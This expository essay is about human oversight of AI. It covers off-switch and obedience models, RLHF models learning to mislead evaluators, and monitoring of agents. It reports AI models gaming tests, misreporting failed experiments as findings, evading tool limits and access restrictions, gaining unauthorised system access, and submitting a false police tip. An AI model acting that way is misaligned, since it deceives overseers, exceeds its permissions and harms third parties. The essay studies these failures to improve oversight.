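As the robot improves, the person must also improve to remain worth asking. The possible gain from asking also shrinks. A person who never makes a mistake adds 1 point per action when the robot is right 95 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 points when it is right 99 per cent of the time, which may not be worth the time they spend answering.

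Higher stakes change this. If a bad action loses 1,000 points instead of 20, a robot that is right 99.9 per cent of the time should still defer to anyone who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. This supports asking for approval of a few dangerous actions even when the system is very reliable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result. If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad. A robot that is certain of an action's value should defer only to someone who never errs, because it expects any disagreement to be a mistake. The robot therefore has reason to defer because it is uncertain what the person wants and the person can choose accordingly. If the robot treated the off switch as going off at random, deferring would never be better than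 its best other option.

Their example of someone the robot should not defer to is a toddler in a self-driving car. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to understand a problem with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

The game covers a single decision, and the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less confident than it should be produces less value. In their simulations, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

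### Mistakes that favour the system

A single error rate hides an important difference between vetoing a good action and allowing a bad one. With separate rates,

gain from deferring instead of acting = P(bad) × loss × share of bad actions vetoed − P(good) × benefit × share of good actions vetoed.

For the robot that is right 95 per cent of the time, the gain is 1 × (share of bad actions vetoed) − 9.5 × (share of good actions vetoed). A person who vetoes 70 per cent of bad actions and 2 per cent of good ones adds 0.7 − 0.19 = 0.51 points per action. If the bad actions become more convincing and the person vetoes only 10 per cent of them, the result is a loss of 0.09 points per action. Someone who approves everything only adds delay.

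Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That may be wrong if the most harmful actions are also the hardest to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls their assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A designer still has to estimate these statistics, and people's error rates can change as the system changes.

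### Why an overconfident system should still obey

All these calculations depend on the robot's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the person errs 5 per cent of the time, and the robot puts its own chance of being right at 99 per cent when it is really 60 per cent. The robot acts, which is worth −2 points, when deferring would have been worth 5.3, so it loses 7.3 points. If it instead puts its chance at 60 per cent when it is really 99 per cent, it defers when it should have acted and loses only 0.3 points.

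If the person is competent, this is a good reason to defer when the robot's confidence is in doubt. The argument is much weaker if the person errs 30 per cent of the time, because the two losses are then 3.8 and 2.8 points.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines where overconfidence might come from. In its model, a person gives a robot an order at each step. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about various features of the outcome, then either obeys or does something it estimates to be better.

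They first show that, if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better unless the person's orders are always optimal. After enough orders, the robot has learned the person's wishes well enough to recognise a mistake, and it follows only the orders that are in fact the best. Disobedience helps most when the person makes many mistakes, but the robot also learns most slowly from such people because their orders are less reliable evidence.

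The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the toaster robot scores each path only on speed and on how intact the bread stays. Path A scores 3 on both, path B 2 and path C 1. Path A passes close to a child, so the operator orders B. No weights can make B the best path, because A is best if the weights add up to more than zero and C is best if they add up to less. A robot that has learned to value speed and intact bread will therefore ignore the order and take path A past the child. If it also measured its distance from people, some weights would make B best, and it could obey.

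In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and some would have done better by always obeying. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still learned to do better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the same action. If its features are right, the weights nearly always will. If they often don't, as with path B, a feature is probably missing, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without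 the check, and it did no worse when nothing was missing.

However, the simulated people made only random errors. A real operator who gives a careless order could produce the same signal as one who knows about the child. CASA, which hands back control when no goal on its list explains the operator's steering, has the same problem. In both cases the mistake makes the robot too obedient, which is safer than making it not obedient enough if the person is competent and leaving them in control is not already dangerous.

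Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now. This leaves open how anyone would know that a robot was ready. One way to find out is to have the robot obey each order but record what it would have done instead. If reviewers usually side with the robot when the two differ, its judgement may deserve more weight, though this again depends on the reviewers being able to recognise the better action.

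### When wrong answers look right

Language models are a hard test of that last ability. Developers train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which applies the comparison method to written answers. Comparison should keep working longer than the other channels, but it can teach a model to produce answers that look right but aren't.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares people's judgements with known correct answers, before and after models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On programming tasks, the trained models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the human evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. The models learned to mislead people during ordinary training, whereas in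 earlier experiments researchers had deliberately made the rewards easy to exploit.

For example, suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list, and the judge tests the program on three lists, each with an odd number of entries. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes all three tests, but it gives the wrong answer for most lists with an even number of entries, where the median is the average of the middle two. Training rewards the model when its program passes the tests, so it gives the model no incentive to handle even-length lists correctly.

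Approval rates can then rise even if the system's work does not improve. Suppose half of 100 programs are correct, and judges approve all the correct ones and 20 per cent of the faulty ones. They approve 60 programs, of which 10 are faulty. If training makes the faulty programs more convincing, so that judges approve 60 per cent of them, they approve 80 programs, of which 30 are faulty. The approval rate has risen by 20 points, but still only half the programs are correct.

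The paper also warns that models researchers have trained to deceive are a poor test of whether a method can catch this unintended kind of misleading output. A method may catch planted deceptions and still miss the errors that ordinary training produces.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still produce convincing mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, and graded the results by the same standards as human work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

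Two of the failures show how much the kind of output affects whether a person can spot a mistake. Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, and anyone looking at it could see the problem. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it, so someone had to look at how the experiment worked to find the error.

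The experts did find the fault, so recognition still worked for people who knew the field and had time to check. But Hong and colleagues note that a person still has to evaluate the work and fix each mistake, even when most of the output is good. Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. In the terms of the deference calculation, the model is usually right, a mistake does little harm, and a person can see it quickly.

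### Keeping up with software agents

A software agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or using websites. Its user can approve each action in advance, interrupt the agent or redirect it in words. These controls resemble takeovers and verbal coaching, except that a software agent can usually wait for an answer without a physical mishap such as dropping an object.

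The number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight. A user who approves 98 of 100 requests may have read them all and found two bad ones, or may have clicked through most of them without reading. Planting a few harmful requests that the software will not carry out is one way to tell the difference. If the user approves six out of ten planted requests, they are vetoing only 40 per cent of bad actions. This is like calibrating *β* with a goal the system already knows, and it has a similar weakness, because people who expect a test may read more carefully than usual.

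Approval also cannot help with actions that nobody sees. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that the company's model Claude took without anyone intending it to:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
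- using URL-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but some took a long time to find.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July 2026 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

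Anyone who read the tip and knew that a language model had written it would have seen that it was false, without needing to be cleverer than the model. No one noticed in time because no one was watching the agent. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. As with the flipped Lego block, the omission became obvious once someone had seen the result.

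Another error took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it omitted a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic did not identify that set until August.

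Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have done this alone, since reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. The result is still weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests. A review that catches only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time. All four also came from tests that the same partner had built, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find. Anything the first stage failed to flag also never reached the second stage.

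### Can AI help the judge?

When people cannot keep up with a model's work, the obvious remedy is to have another model examine it. This helper can point to the line of a program that fails or the step of an argument that does not follow, so the person only has to check that point. For the program that computes a median, the helper could supply a four-entry list on which it fails. Running the program on that list takes a few seconds and much less skill than finding the fault.

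However, models may rate their own work too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce their bias towards their own output and could make it worse. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on more capable models being fairer judges.

The bias matters most where people still do better work than the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If a company asked a biased model to choose between the model's version and a better one by an employee, the model might choose its own.

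This bias is a strong reason not to let a model give the final verdict. It is less damaging in a helper that has to give evidence, since a person who doesn't trust the helper can still check that evidence, such as a list on which a program fails. But a biased helper can also do harm by leaving out flaws, because the person can check and reject a false report but has nothing to check when a flaw isn't mentioned.

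The benefit therefore depends on whether the person and the helper miss the same things. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds the fault in 40 of 100 faulty programs, and a helper finds it in 70. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will find the fault in 82. If the helper finds everything the reviewer does, the total stays at 70. If the reviewer stops looking and relies on a helper that finds only 30 faults in programs it wrote itself, the result is worse than if the reviewer had worked alone.

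Using a different model as the helper and hiding who wrote the work should reduce the bias, although different models can still share blind spots. People can also test a helper by giving it work with known faults, including some that a similar model made on its own. The evidence supports using AI to find problems that a person can then confirm, but not treating a model's failure to find problems as proof that there are none.

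### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Most of the evidence for sharing control comes from tasks in which failure is easy to see. If a robot drops a slice of bread, the judge can see it on the floor even if they missed the drop. A false step in a 100-step argument leaves no such visible sign. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 10 per cent chance of checking the false one, and may not recognise the error even then. Results from robotics therefore probably overestimate how well comparisons and corrections will work for a system whose output people cannot easily check.

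The difference between physical and software tasks is one of degree. The hand that only seemed to grasp an object fooled its judges in a physical task, and some software errors, such as a crash, are obvious. People's ability to catch a mistake depends on whether it shows up in something they will look at.

Some software tasks can also be checked without human judgement. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Research results can be checked by measurement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent one from human researchers that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands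 of dollars' worth of computing time. Because the researchers could measure the gain, they did not have to rely on the models' own accounts.

In other respects, software is easier to oversee than a robot. Engineers can run an agent on a copy of a system, return the copy to an earlier state and repeat the attempt with one change. They can also hold an action for review, which is impossible once a slice of bread is falling. Delaying the false police tip by a week for review would have harmed no one.
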